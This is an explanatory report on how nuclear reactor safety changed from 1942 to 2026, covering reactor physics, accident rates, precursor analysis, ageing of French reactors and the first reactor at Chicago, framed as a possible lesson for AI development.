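# How the safety of nuclear reactors changed from 1942 to 2026, and what this can show about AI

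## How a reactor works, how it fails, and what "safer" can mean

A nuclear reactor sustains a chain reaction of splitting atoms at a controlled rate and carries off the heat. The first one ran in Chicago in December 1942, and several hundred now supply about a tenth of the world's electricity. People who work on artificial intelligence ask whether the earliest reactors were safer or riskier than later ones, and what caused the change, because they too are building powerful machines before anyone has much experience of how such machines fail. Some expect early AI systems to be safer than later ones, since weak systems can do little damage, and others expect them to be more dangerous, since nobody has yet learned from accidents. The nuclear record can support both views, partly because a reactor can become safer in one sense while becoming more dangerous in another.

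### The chain reaction

When a nucleus of uranium-235 absorbs a neutron, it usually splits, giving off heat and two or three new neutrons. Some of these leak out of the fuel, some are absorbed by material that does not split, and the rest can split more nuclei. The multiplication factor, k, is the number of fission neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the generation before. If k is below 1, the reaction dies away. If k is exactly 1, the power holds steady and engineers call the reactor "critical", which is the normal condition of a running plant. If k is above 1, the power rises. The value of k gives the direction in which power is changing, not its level, so a reactor can be critical at almost no power, as Sanchez, Grove and Myers (2021) point out in *Module 10 Reactor Physics*, a Los Alamos training course.

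Operators adjust k with control rods, which contain a neutron absorber such as boron. Most neutrons leave the nucleus at the instant it splits. In a water-cooled reactor, these "prompt" neutrons cause the next round of fissions within about a ten-thousandth of a second. If all neutrons were prompt and k rose to 1.001, the power would multiply by 2.7 every tenth of a second, and by more than 20,000 in one second. Control rods take seconds to move, so they could not stop the rise in time.

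A reactor can be controlled because a small share of its neutrons are released late. Some fragments of split nuclei emit a neutron only after they decay, with half-lives from about a fifth of a second to 56 seconds. For uranium-235, these delayed neutrons make up 0.65% of the total, according to *Prompt and Delayed Neutrons*, part of a U.S. Department of Energy handbook for plant staff. They lengthen the average time between neutron generations from a ten-thousandth of a second to nearly a tenth. With k at 1.001, the power therefore takes about a minute to multiply by 2.7, which gives an operator or a machine time to act.

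The protection lasts only while the reactor needs delayed neutrons to sustain the chain reaction. Once k exceeds 1 by about 0.0065, the prompt neutrons can sustain it alone. The reactor is then "prompt critical", and its power grows on a scale of milliseconds or less. Sanchez and colleagues compare a k of 1.000 with a k of 1.007, which is only slightly higher but beyond any control mechanism. The margin is narrower with plutonium-239 as the fuel, because only 0.21% of its neutrons are delayed.

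Such a power surge can suddenly turn the cooling water into steam and burst the reactor, as happened at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in 1986, but it cannot cause a nuclear explosion like a bomb's. *Safety of Nuclear Power Reactors*, an industry account from the World Nuclear Association, attributes this to the fuel. Uranium-235 makes up no more than about 5% of the fuel in a commercial power reactor, and a bomb needs a far higher share.

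Much then depends on whether k rises or falls as a reactor heats up. In most designs it falls, which engineers call negative feedback. Water in these reactors carries heat away and slows neutrons down, which makes them better at splitting uranium-235. If the water gets hotter or boils, it thins out, fewer neutrons slow down, and the reaction weakens by itself. Hotter fuel also captures more neutrons without splitting. Sanchez and colleagues work through the effect for Flattop, a small metal assembly used for experiments, whose metal expands when heated and lets more neutrons escape. If its operators start it a tenth of the way from critical to prompt critical, a temperature rise of 33 degrees Celsius is enough to stop the reaction from growing.

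In the 1950s and 1960s, engineers in Idaho drove several experimental reactors to destruction to check that large power surges stop on their own. The World Nuclear Association reports that the surges did stop. Negative feedback limits a surge, but may do so too late to save the reactor.

Positive feedback, by contrast, amplifies a rise in power. At Chernobyl, graphite blocks slowed the neutrons, while the cooling water mainly absorbed them. When the water boiled, the steam absorbed fewer neutrons but the graphite still slowed them, so k rose, and the extra heat boiled more water.

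### Heat after shutdown, and the barriers around the fuel

Pushing in the control rods stops the chain reaction within seconds, but the fuel keeps producing heat because the fragments of split nuclei are radioactive and go on decaying. After a long run, this decay heat is 6 or 7% of full power at the moment of shutdown, a little over 1% an hour later, and roughly 0.5% after a day. A plant that generates 1,000 megawatts of electricity produces about 3,000 megawatts of heat, so a day after shutdown its fuel still gives off about 15 megawatts, enough to boil away some 20 tonnes of water an hour. Operators can't switch decay heat off, so the plant has to keep cooling its fuel for days and weeks after shutdown.

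If the cooling fails, the fuel overheats and may melt. Overheating that melts or breaks up part of the fuel is called core damage, whether or not any radioactivity escapes. At Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in 2011, the reactors shut down as intended when an earthquake struck, but a tsunami disabled their cooling about an hour later, and three cores melted within three days. Staff had hours, and at some reactors days, to improvise ways to remove the heat. Operators can do less in an accident like Chernobyl, where the chain reaction went out of control and the failure was over in seconds.

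Several barriers stand between the radioactive fragments and the public. The fuel is a hard ceramic that holds most of them. Sealed tubes of zirconium alloy, called the cladding, enclose the fuel pellets. A steel pressure vessel with walls up to 30 centimetres thick surrounds the fuel and its cooling water. The containment, a reinforced concrete structure with walls at least a metre thick, surrounds the vessel. When the cladding breaks, the first substances to escape are those that vaporise easily. The important ones are iodine and caesium, which were the main radioactive substances released at Fukushima.

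The barriers are part of a wider principle called defence in depth, which uses several successive barriers and safety systems so that no single failure causes a release. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Comparing Nuclear Accident Risks with Those from Other Energy Sources* (2010) describes five lines of defence. The first is a sensible site and sound construction, followed by control systems, emergency safety systems, the containment, and a plan to protect people outside the plant. All of them would have to fail before the public came to harm. This reasoning is good as long as the lines fail independently, but much weaker if one flood or power cut can disable several together.

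The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, shows why the containment building, the last physical barrier, matters. About half of one reactor's core melted, but the containment held and very little radioactivity got out. Chernobyl had no strong containment building.

### How engineers sort reactors and accidents

The industry groups reactor designs into generations. Generation I consists of the prototypes of the 1950s and 1960s, such as Shippingport in Pennsylvania, which started up in 1957. Generation II plants, built from the late 1960s into the 1990s, include most of those now running and the reactors that melted down at Fukushima, which dated from 1971 to 1975. Generation III began in 1996 with the Advanced Boiling Water Reactor at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa in Japan. Later, further improved designs are labelled III+, among them the American AP1000, which first ran in China in 2018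 and can cool itself for a time without pumps. Generation IV consists of proposed designs, such as reactors cooled by molten salt, that developers mostly hope to build from the 2030s on. A plant's generation describes only its original design. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency stresses that owners have added safety equipment to the older plants over the years, so a Generation II reactor in 2026 poses a different risk from the same reactor in 1975.

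The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the nuclear body of the United Nations system, introduced the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale in 1990 to rate the severity of single events. Levels 1 to 3 are incidents, levels 4 to 7 are accidents, and each level is about ten times as severe as the one below it, according to the IAEA's *The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale*. Ratings are based on harm to people and the environment, damage to the barriers, and the weakening of defence in depth, so an accident can rank high without killing anyone. Three Mile Island is rated level 5. Only Chernobyl and Fukushima have reached level 7, according to Our World in Data's *Nuclear Energy* (2020). Because level 7 is the highest, both have the same rating, although Chernobyl's explosion and radiation killed 30 people within a few months and the Japanese government has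 attributed one death to radiation at Fukushima.

Analysts compare accident rates per reactor-year, which is one reactor operating for one year. Commercial plants have accumulated more than 20,000 reactor-years. Serious accidents are too rare to give good statistics, so engineers also rely on probabilistic risk assessment, which calculates accident frequency by combining the probabilities of equipment failures and human errors.

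### Four meanings of "safer"

"Safer" can mean fewer core-damage accidents per reactor-year. This is the measure engineers and regulators use most, and under it Three Mile Island and Chernobyl each count as one accident.

"Safer" can also mean less harm per accident. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency writes that in the early 1960s core damage could well have led to a large release of radioactivity, and that better fuel, cooling circuits and containments have since made such a release less likely. In its figures, the calculated frequency of large releases has fallen faster than that of core damage. If those calculations are right, newer designs are safer in both senses.

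Comparing nuclear power with other ways of making electricity requires measuring deaths per unit of electricity. Our World in Data's *What are the safest and cleanest sources of energy?* puts coal at 24.6 deaths per terawatt-hour, counting accidents and air pollution, and nuclear power at about 0.03. A terawatt-hour is a year's electricity for about 150,000 people in the European Union. The nuclear figure is 433 deaths from Chernobyl plus 2,314 from Fukushima, divided by the 96,876 terawatt-hours that nuclear plants generated from 1965 to 2021.

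Both numbers are less certain than they appear. The evacuation caused nearly all the Fukushima deaths, and so more than four fifths of the nuclear total. Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?* lists the causes as stress and exhaustion, illness after hospitals closed, and suicide. The Chernobyl toll depends on how risky very small doses of radiation are assumed to be. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency gives up to 33,000 deaths over 70 years, assuming that any dose, however small, carries a proportionate risk. Using that figure raises the nuclear rate more than tenfold, to about 0.36, which is still less than a fiftieth of the rate for coal.

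The calculation also leaves out any harm from normal operation. *National analysis of cancer mortality and proximity to nuclear power plants*, published in February 2026, associates living near American plants with about 4,300 cancer deaths a year among people aged 65 and over. If the plants caused those deaths, the nuclear rate would be far higher, at around 5 deaths per terawatt-hour. But the study is weak evidence for revising the figure, because it used distance from the plants, not measured radiation doses, and so cannot separate the plants' effects from those of other differences between places.

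Coal's death rate also varies. The figure of 24.6 comes from a 2007 study of European plants with good pollution controls, and Our World in Data thinks the true world average may be between 93 and 224. In the United States, the rate has fallen. In *Mortality risk from United States coal electricity generation*, Henneman, Choirat and colleagues (2023) used records from Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans, to estimate deaths from the fine particles that coal plants emit. These deaths averaged more than 43,000 a year between 1999 and 2007 and fell to 1,600 by 2020, according to George Mason University's *New paper in Science quantifies mortality risk from power-plant pollution* (2023). American coal plants generated nearly 2,000 terawatt-hours a year in the earlier period and under 800 in 2020, so the rate fell from over 20 deaths per terawatt-hour to about 2.

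Deaths per unit of electricity can mislead about early reactors in particular, because the rate depends on output as well as on accidents:

deaths per terawatt-hour = (accidents per reactor-year × deaths per accident) ÷ (terawatt-hours per reactor-year)

A 1,000-megawatt plant that runs 80% of the time generates about 7 terawatt-hours a year, and a 60-megawatt prototype generates about 0.4. If the two had equally frequent and equally deadly accidents, the prototype would have about seventeen times as many deaths per terawatt-hour, only because it generated less electricity.

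An average over past years is a poor guide to the worst case, meaning the most harm that one accident could do. Hydropower shows this. It has caused 1.3 deaths per terawatt-hour since 1965, nearly all of them from the failure of the Banqiao Dam in China in 1975, which killed about 171,000 people. Without Banqiao the rate would be 0.04, close to that of nuclear power. An analyst using only the record up to 1974 would have had little reason to expect such a disaster.

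Reactors can become safer by one of these measures and more dangerous by another. If a design change made core damage ten times rarer but each accident twenty times as harmful, the accident rate would improve, but the expected harm per reactor-year would double and the worst case would become much worse. Anyone who says that reactors became safer or more dangerous therefore has to specify the measure.

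The difference between experimental and commercial reactors, which did different work under different conditions, also affects all the counts. Engineers built some experimental reactors to push them to their limits, and in Idaho beyond them. Many were also tiny. The critical assemblies that Sanchez and colleagues describe run at milliwatts to kilowatts and contain very few radioactive fragments, so an accident could kill someone standing beside one but could hardly contaminate a region. Mixing the two groups also distorts the rates. Visualizing Energy counts ten core-damage events, many of them at experimental reactors, and divides them by the operating years of the commercial industry, which makes commercial plants look worse than they were. Leaving out experimental reactors altogether, however, would exclude a large share of the first reactors.

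## The accident record per year of reactor operation

The estimated frequency of core melts depends heavily on which accidents are counted. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2012), in *How did Fukushima-Daiichi core meltdown change the probability of nuclear accidents?*, list ten core-melt accidents between 1959 and 2011, counting the three melted cores at Fukushima as one accident. Power reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years by then, so the average is one accident in 1,450 reactor-years. But the rate fell over time. Five of the ten accidents happened by 1969, when the world had few reactors, and only one happened after 1989, when more than 400 were operating.

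### How the count changes the rate

Three of the ten accidents happened at experimental or demonstration reactors: the Sodium Reactor Experiment in California (1959), SL-1 in Idaho (1961) and Fermi 1 in Michigan (1966). Three others were small. At Saint-Laurent in France, 50 kilograms of the more than 100 tonnes of fuel melted in 1969, and one of more than a thousand fuel channels melted in 1980. At Greifswald in East Germany, some fuel overheated in 1989 but did not melt. *Open Comprehensive Nuclear Events Database* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018) counts only accidents at commercial plants that melted at least 1% of the core, which excludes all six. Five reactors qualify: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima.

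*Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects* (Rose and Sweeting, 2018) also leaves out experimental and military reactors. It includes a 1967 partial melt at Chapelcross in Scotland and counts Fukushima once, for a total of four accidents.

| Accidents in the count | Number | Reactor-years | Average rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All core melts on the list of Escobar Rangel and Lévêque, Fukushima once | 10 | 14,500 | 1 in 1,450 |
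| At least 1% of a commercial core, Fukushima three times | 5 | 15,000 | 1 in 3,000 |
| Power reactors only, by Rose and Sweeting's count, Fukushima once | 4 | 14,766 | 1 in 3,700 |
| At least 1% of a commercial core, Fukushima once | 3 | 15,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Chernobyl and Fukushima only | 2 | 15,000 | 1 in 7,500 |

All these figures are defensible, though they differ by a factor of five. Fukushima should count three times in an estimate of the chance that a particular reactor will melt down, but only once in an estimate of how many disasters to expect, because a single tsunami caused all three meltdowns.

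The rate is also uncertain because it rests on only four accidents, and there could easily have been two or eight by chance. Rose and Sweeting calculate, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is between one in 1,442 and one in 13,548 reactor-years. Bizet and Lévêque (2016), in *Bayesian and non Bayesian assessments of the risks of nuclear accidents*, note that at a rate of one in 10,000 reactor-years, a fleet of 400 reactors would have a major accident every 25 years.

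Such a rate is also easy to misread as a probability. Two months after Fukushima, Benjamin Dessus and Bernard Laponche argued in a French newspaper that a nuclear accident in Europe within 30 years was certain. They divided four destroyed reactors by 14,000 reactor-years, multiplied the result by Europe's 143 reactors and by 30 years, and got more than 100%. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque object that no probability can exceed 1. Dessus and Laponche had calculated the expected number of accidents, about 1.2. If accidents occur independently at that average rate, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−1.2), or about 70%. This figure still assumes that European reactors over those 30 years would be as dangerous as the world's reactors had been on average since the 1950s.

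### Whether the rate fell

Escobar Rangel and Lévêque test that assumption with a series of models. Each model treats the number of core melts in a year as a Poisson variable, the standard description of rare events that happen at random. The average number of melts is the accident rate multiplied by the number of reactors in operation, so one accident among ten reactors is evidence of a much higher accident rate than one among 400.

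Their simplest model assumes a constant rate from 1955 to 2011 and gives 6.7 core melts per 10,000 reactor-years. Without Fukushima the estimate would be 6.2, so the accident raises it by only 8%. A second version starts from an earlier engineering calculation of the risk, which the two economists treat as equivalent to observing one accident in 10,000 reactor-years. Adding the ten real accidents and nearly 15,000 real reactor-years gives eleven accidents in about 25,000 reactor-years, or 4.4 per 10,000. Fukushima again raises the estimate by 8%.

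Neither version allows a reactor of 2010 to be safer than one of 1960. The next model does:

accidents per reactor-year = exp(221.887 − 0.11548 × calendar year)

The formula gives 65 core melts per 10,000 reactor-years for 1965 and 0.32 for 2011, about 200 times lower. The rate falls by 11% a year, so it halves every six years. A fall this steep would be very unlikely if the true rate had been constant (p = 0.00004).

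Since 2011, commercial plants have added more than 5,500 reactor-years without another core melt. At a constant 6.7 core melts per 10,000 reactor-years, the expected number would be 3.7 and the chance of seeing none about 2.5%, so that constant rate is hard to defend. The falling rate fits well, with fewer than 0.2 core melts expected over the period. But a steady rate of one in 5,000 reactor-years, the figure for large melts at commercial plants, also fits, since it gives about a one-in-three chance of no large melts in the period.

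The record is therefore good evidence that core melts were more frequent in the 1960s than afterwards, but it doesn't reliably show that their rate kept halving. Much of the decline comes from early accidents at experimental reactors and from melts too small to meet the 1% threshold. Only three accidents, in 1979, 1986 and 2011, meet the strict definition, which is too few to estimate a trend.

Escobar Rangel and Lévêque are best known for another model, in which Fukushima raises the estimated risk enormously. This model treats the information from accidents in neighbouring years as related, because most of the fleet stays the same from one year to the next and improvements take time to spread. It therefore gives recent years more weight than distant ones. They estimated the weighting from the data and found that each year's evidence keeps 81% of its weight a year later, and so loses half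 of it in about three and a half years. When Fukushima happened, the most recent earlier accident on the list, Greifswald, was 22 years old and kept about 1% of its weight. The model's estimate of the risk in 2010 was therefore very low, and it rose enormously when Fukushima was added at full weight.

| Model | Core melts per 10,000 reactor-years, without Fukushima | With Fukushima | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
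| Constant rate | 6.2 | 6.7 | up 8% |
| Constant rate, starting from an engineering estimate | 4.1 | 4.4 | up 8% |
| Steadily falling rate | 0.10 | 0.32 | 3.3 times |
| Recent years weigh more | 0.44 | 19.5 | 44 times |

The paper's abstract describes this last increase as tenfold, but the estimates in the paper differ by a factor of 44. In the summary of the journal version, *How Fukushima Dai-ichi core meltdown changed the probability of nuclear accidents*, Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2014) give no multiple and write only that the increase is greater than in the simpler models.

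They defend a large increase by arguing that Fukushima exposed a general weakness. Evidence of tsunamis higher than 10 metres on that coast had appeared in the 1980s, and both the operator and the regulator ignored it. Other plants may stand on badly chosen sites under equally weak regulators. This is a sensible reason to worry more after the accident, but it does not justify an estimate of 19.5 core melts per 10,000 years of reactor operation, at which a fleet of 433 reactors would suffer a melt in most years. The method discards half its evidence every three or four years, so it is badly suited to accidents that happen decades apart.

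Smaller accidents are more numerous, and Rose and Sweeting used two lists of them to look for a learning effect, a fall in the accident rate as operating experience accumulates. The first list, from the British newspaper The Guardian, held 16 power-plant events rated level 2 or higher on the international scale. Its rate stayed at about one per 1,000 reactor-years, with no sign of learning. The second, from the energy scholar Benjamin Sovacool, held about a hundred accidents. Its rate fell from 10 per 1,000 reactor-years in 1963 to 4 in 2010, a slow improvement given that operating experience grew 150-fold over the same period.

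The second list contains 54 American accidents, but there would have been only about 15 at the rate seen in other countries. American plants may have had more accidents, or American newspapers and regulators may have published more of them. Rose and Sweeting could not tell which.

### Accidents measured in money

An accident rate counts the melting of a few kilograms of fuel the same as Chernobyl. To account for severity, Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette expanded Sovacool's list to 174 accidents between 1946 and 2014 and estimated the cost of each in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015). They included any accident at a nuclear facility, from uranium mines to power plants, that killed someone or did at least $50,000 of damage. The cost covers destroyed property, clean-up, evacuation, lost electricity, fines and legal claims, plus $6 million for each death, all in 2013 dollars. For most of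 the analysis they kept only accidents that cost more than $20 million, since smaller ones often go unreported.

The number of costly accidents per operating reactor fell from the 1970s on, with a marked drop around the time of Chernobyl. Any decline since then is too small to distinguish from chance. The rate settled at 2 to 3 per 1,000 reactor-years, or roughly one accident a year worldwide.

The typical accident also became cheaper. The median loss was $283 million before 1980 and $77 million after, based on 44 and 59 accidents. The largest losses, however, moved the other way. Before 1980, losses far above the median were very rare. After 1980 they follow a Pareto distribution, a curve that falls off slowly:

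chance that a loss exceeds x million dollars = (x ÷ 20)^(−0.55)

By this formula, accidents become only three and a half times rarer each time the loss grows tenfold, so 28% of the accidents above $20 million also exceed $200 million, 8% exceed $2 billion, and 2% exceed $20 billion. As a result, the few largest accidents contribute more to the total cost than all the others together. In the 2015 data, Fukushima alone accounts for nearly 60% of the total cost of all nuclear accidents. The average loss also has no upper limit unless one assumes a maximum possible loss. If that maximum is the loss from Fukushima, the expected loss worldwide is about $1.5 billion a year, and if it is ten times higher, the expected loss is $5.5 billion a year.

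Four of the largest releases of radioactivity, including those at Chernobyl and Fukushima, lie well above the curve that fits the smaller ones, so they may form a separate class. Sornette calls such outliers dragon-kings, and suspects that past a certain point one failure sets off the next until nobody can stop the accident. The statistical test for these outliers uses 15 releases and barely reaches significance (p = 0.04).

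Wheatley and colleagues raise the possibility that safety measures made small accidents rarer but large ones worse, and note that engineers have seen this pattern in other complex systems. This would be important if true, but their data cannot establish it. The change in the accident record dates from about 1980, shortly after Three Mile Island, when the industry tightened its procedures but probably also began to report more minor accidents. Fuller reporting alone would lower the median. The heavy tail depends on a handful of events, and forecasts based on it, such as an even chance of another loss on the scale of Fukushima within 50 years, have what Wheatley and colleagues call "tremendous estimation uncertainty".

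Critics of the data include two of the same researchers, Wheatley and Sornette of the Swiss university ETH Zurich. They later built a new database with nuclear engineers, taking more than 90% of its events from official sources. They describe it as of much higher quality than Sovacool's collection, which relied on English-language reports of many kinds. In the 2018 version, which has 870 civilian events, Fukushima cost between $244 billion and $415 billion, about a third of the total, compared with 60% in the earlier data. Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima together make up about 80%, so the new data still support the conclusion that a few accidents dominate the losses.

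A more basic objection is that money is a poor measure of safety. In 2007 an earthquake shut down the seven reactors at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa in Japan. The plant withstood it well, and the event rates zero on the international scale, yet repairs and lost electricity cost more than $12 billion. In 1975 a worker at Browns Ferry in Alabama, looking for air leaks with a candle, started a fire that disabled safety systems at two reactors. No fuel melted, but Wheatley and colleagues put the cost at $32 billion to $54 billion, nearly all of it for changes to other American plants. Safety improvements that the accident prompted at other plants also make up 90% of the estimated cost of Three Mile Island. This spending pays for protection, so it is odd to count it as harm. At Fukushima, deaths, illness and trauma make up less than a tenth of the cost. The heavy tail in accident costs therefore doesn't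 prove that deaths have an equally heavy tail.

The official severity scale is hardly a better measure. Only 40% of the 174 accidents had a rating, and Fukushima would need a rating between 10 and 11 on the seven-level scale for ratings to match losses. Researchers still find signs that events become rarer only slowly as severity increases. Pazsit and Avdic (2026), in *Search for Scaling Laws in Nuclear and Radiological Events*, reanalysed the ETH Zurich data and concluded that the severity of events may follow a power law, the family of curves that includes the Pareto distribution. The times between successive events fit the pattern expected of independent events occurring at a steady rate.

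*The ETH Zurich Curated Nuclear Events Database* describes a collection that had grown to 1,250 events. Slightly more than half began outside the "nuclear island", the part of a plant that holds the reactor and its immediate systems. Emergency power and emergency cooling failed most often, and human and organisational factors contributed about as much as technical ones. Coverage remains uneven. In the 2018 version, North America had 29% of the world's reactor-years but 55% of the recorded events that mattered for the safety of a reactor core, while Asia had 19% of the reactor-years and 13% of those events. Regulators in the United States, Germany and Switzerland publish much more than those in Russia, China or India, so a country may have few recorded events because its regulator publishes little.

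### Near misses

Because core damage is so rare, engineers also study precursors, which are events that did not damage a core but would have with further failures. For example, the 2011 tsunami that struck Fukushima Daiichi also flooded Fukushima Daini, a plant about 10 kilometres to the south. One of Daini's four outside power lines survived, and the staff managed to keep all four reactors cool.

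The United States has collected precursors systematically for longer than any other country. According to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set up a programme in the summer of 1979, shortly after Three Mile Island, and analysed events going back to 1969. Its analysts estimate how likely each event was to lead to core damage, given what had already failed. For example, if two of three emergency generators failed, they calculate the chance that the third would also have failed.

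The reasoning from precursors to an accident rate is short. The expected number of core-damage accidents is the sum, over everything that might go wrong at a plant, of the probability that it goes wrong multiplied by the probability that core damage then follows. Nobody can list everything that might go wrong. But a long record shows what did, so analysts add up the second probability for the events that happened:

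core damage frequency ≈ (p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + …) ÷ reactor-years

Here p₁ is the chance that the first precursor would have led to core damage, p₂ the chance for the second, and so on. Suppose three precursors occur in 1,000 reactor-years, with chances of 10%, 1% and 0.1%. These chances add up to 0.111 expected accidents, or about 1.1 per 10,000 reactor-years, although no accident took place.

As in this example, a few events dominate the sum. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, reports in *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors* that the programme examined 63,005 events and conditions from 1969 to 2005. Only 262 had a chance of core damage above one in a million, and three, including the Browns Ferry fire, had a chance above one in ten. Those three add at least 0.3 expected accidents to the sum, while the 140 events with chances between one in 10,000 and one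 in 1,000 together add at most 0.14.

*Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018) uses the American precursors to trace the core damage frequency over time. It finds that the frequency fell by a factor of about 100 after Three Mile Island, and attributes the fall to new equipment and to lessons from the accident. The NRC's estimate of the frequency for 1969 to 1979 is 23 per 10,000 reactor-years, and the precursors support a figure below 1 per 10,000 for recent decades.

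The size of the fall depends on which years one compares and how one counts Three Mile Island. Averaged over all years since 1980, the estimate is 0.6 per 10,000 reactor-years. The same paper's figures imply about 22 for the years before, so the average fell by a factor of about 36. Roughly half of the earlier figure comes from Three Mile Island, which the NRC enters with a probability of 1 because the core did melt. Wheatley and colleagues think this probability is too high because the valve that stuck open might have closed. Leaving the accident out reduces the fall to a factor of about 17. That is still large, and it is based on dozens of events, whereas the count of core melts is based on only a few. It is the best evidence in the accident record that a fleet of reactors became safer while mostly the same plants kept running.

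The method can miss serious dangers, however, as the figures for Japan, South Korea and India show. Without the events of March 2011, precursors in those three countries point to 1.4 core-damage accidents per 10,000 reactor-years, about the same as in western Europe. At that rate, one would have expected 0.4 damaged cores in their 2,800 reactor-years, but there were three. Precursors reveal dangers that have already occurred in a milder form, and Japanese plants had seen few such warnings of the tsunami. The NRC's models for calculating probabilities also failed to cover 30% of the significant American precursors between 2000 and 2010. Estimates for other countries are much rougher, because Wheatley and colleagues had to infer each probability from the event's rating on the international scale.

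In the United States the decline appears to have ended. An earlier annual report by the NRC found that the number of precursors and their combined risk had both fallen over the preceding decade. Hunter (2025), in *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*, counts 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, the fewest in any ten-year period since the programme began, but finds no significant trend within those years. Two of the 74, both losses of outside power, account for about 65% of the risk. Failures of emergency diesel generators, which power the cooling systems when outside power is lost, have become more common. The last three years of the period had 16 precursors involving these failures, equal to the highest three-year total on record, from 1990 to 1992.

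*Comprehensive empirical assessment of nuclear power risks* (Ayoub and Sornette, 2022) later applied the same approach to the whole world. It attributes 95% of the risk to external causes, although they account for a much smaller share of events. Ayoub and Sornette calculate that if new designs dealt with these causes, an accident on the scale of Fukushima would happen about once in 300 years across the world's fleet, or once in about 120,000 reactor-years if the fleet has 400 reactors. No existing fleet has run long enough to confirm this estimate of what designers could achieve.

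### Age and design in the French fleet

Averages for a whole fleet cannot show whether a given reactor becomes safer or more dangerous as it ages. France is a good place to study this, because one company, EDF, runs all its power reactors and reports to one regulator. For *Are Older Nuclear Reactors Less Safe?*, Bizet, Bonev and Lévêque (2017) obtained records of all 19,575 safety events that EDF had reported from 1973 to 2015 at 58 reactors on 19 sites. Nearly all the events were minor, and a typical reactor reports about one a month.

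The total number of reports rose over time, which could mean that safety got worse, that the regulator asked for more reports, or that staff became better at noticing faults. Bizet and colleagues therefore concentrated on two kinds of event that a plant can hardly overlook or hide. One is an automatic shutdown, which the grid operator sees at once because the plant stops delivering electricity. The other is the unplanned use of an emergency safety system, which inspectors specifically look for. Between 1997 and 2015, the average reactor had 1.1 automatic shutdowns a year and used an emergency system about once every three years.

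It is harder to separate the effect of a reactor's age from the effects of the calendar year and the reactor's cohort. The calendar year matters because rules and knowledge change for everyone. Cohort matters because reactors in different cohorts were built at different times and to different designs. A reactor's age is the current year minus the year it started up, so any two of these quantities determine the third. No amount of data can therefore separate all three effects without a further assumption. For example, if reactors from 1980 had more shutdowns in 2010 than reactors from 1990, the older reactors might have been worn out at 30, or they might have been worse from the start.

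Bizet and colleagues address this problem by comparing reactors on the same site, which share a design, managers and a source of cooling water but started up in different years. If the older reactor has more shutdowns in the same calendar year, age is a plausible cause. The comparison depends on the assumption that the reactors differ in nothing else that affects shutdowns. They are also often only a year or two apart, so there is little variation in age from which to estimate its effect.

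The results fit what reliability engineers call a bathtub curve. Failures are frequent at first, become rarer as staff learn and repair early faults, and increase again as materials wear out. At Belleville, the reference site in the calculation, the expected number of automatic shutdowns is proportional to exp(−0.37 × age + 0.010 × age²). The expected number falls by 23% between a reactor's fifth and sixth year, reaches its minimum at about 18 years, and rises by 27% between the thirtieth and thirty-first year.

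The curve varies considerably from site to site. Most sites follow the bathtub pattern, but at Paluel, on the Channel coast, shutdowns first rise with age and then fall. Bizet and colleagues therefore advise against a single maximum age for all reactors, which might close safe plants and keep unsafe ones running. Refurbishment also complicates comparisons by age. The French regulator, ASNR, holds that the safety review each reactor undergoes after about 40 years, together with the improvements it requires, brings old plants close to the safety level of third-generation designs. In July 2025 it set conditions for running the country's 1,300-megawatt reactors for up to 50 years.

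The finding on age has also changed with the method. In a version from February 2017, Bizet and colleagues compared reactors grouped by size rather than reactors on the same site. Age appeared harmful throughout the period for the 900-megawatt reactors, but the effect shrank. An extra year of age was associated with 15% more shutdowns in 1997 and 6% more in 2014. The early improvement appeared in the October 2017 version, which introduced the comparison within sites. Bizet and colleagues kept that result in 2022, with a sample of about 13,000 incidents. The later method is better because it avoids attributing the effects of a poor site to age. But the conclusion depends so much on the choice of comparison that it deserves only moderate confidence, and minor shutdowns are a very indirect measure of the risk of a core melting.

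Newer reactor designs did not always have fewer reported events. The four 1,450-megawatt reactors, the last and largest that France completed in the period, reported significantly more events than the 900-megawatt reactors of the 1970s and 1980s. They also had more automatic shutdowns, so more candid reporting cannot fully explain the difference. The regulator attributes it to the more complex design, which caused many faults in the first years of operation. Among the 900-megawatt reactors, however, those of the oldest of three successive designs reported the most events, as did those of the older of two designs among the 1,300-megawatt reactors.

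## The first reactors, 1942 to 1966

The first reactor ran for 28 minutes in the middle of a city and harmed nobody. Between 1952 and 1966, accidents damaged the fuel of at least six early reactors in Canada, the United States and Britain. Three men died in one accident, and another spread radioactive iodine over farmland. The other accidents mostly wrecked equipment.

### Chicago Pile-1

In 1942 the American atomic bomb project needed to show that a chain reaction could sustain itself. General Leslie Groves, the project's director, had ordered a building for the experiment outside Chicago, but construction fell behind. The physicists instead used a racquets court under the stands of the University of Chicago's stadium. Arthur Compton, who headed the work there, did not ask the university's president for permission because the president would have had to refuse. This account comes from *The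 Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, a web essay from If Anyone Builds It that uses the episode to argue about artificial intelligence. The Atomic Heritage Foundation adds that Enrico Fermi, who led the experiment, had given assurances that an accident was very unlikely.

The reactor was a pile of about 350 tonnes of graphite, which slows neutrons, with some 42 tonnes of uranium metal and oxide embedded in it. It had no cooling system and no containment. The team had already built 30 smaller piles to measure how the materials behaved, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *The First Reactor* (1982).

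The physicists also measured the main pile as it grew. Uranium releases a few neutrons by itself, and each of these sets off more fissions the closer the pile is to critical size, so the neutron count climbs without limit as the pile approaches that size. *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (Fermi, 1952) describes how the team used this to predict the critical size. They divided the square of the pile's effective radius by the neutron count, which gives a number that falls to zero at the critical size. This number was 390 after 15 layers, 70 after 45 and 9.5 after 54, a trend that would reach zero at about layer 56. They stopped building at layer 57.

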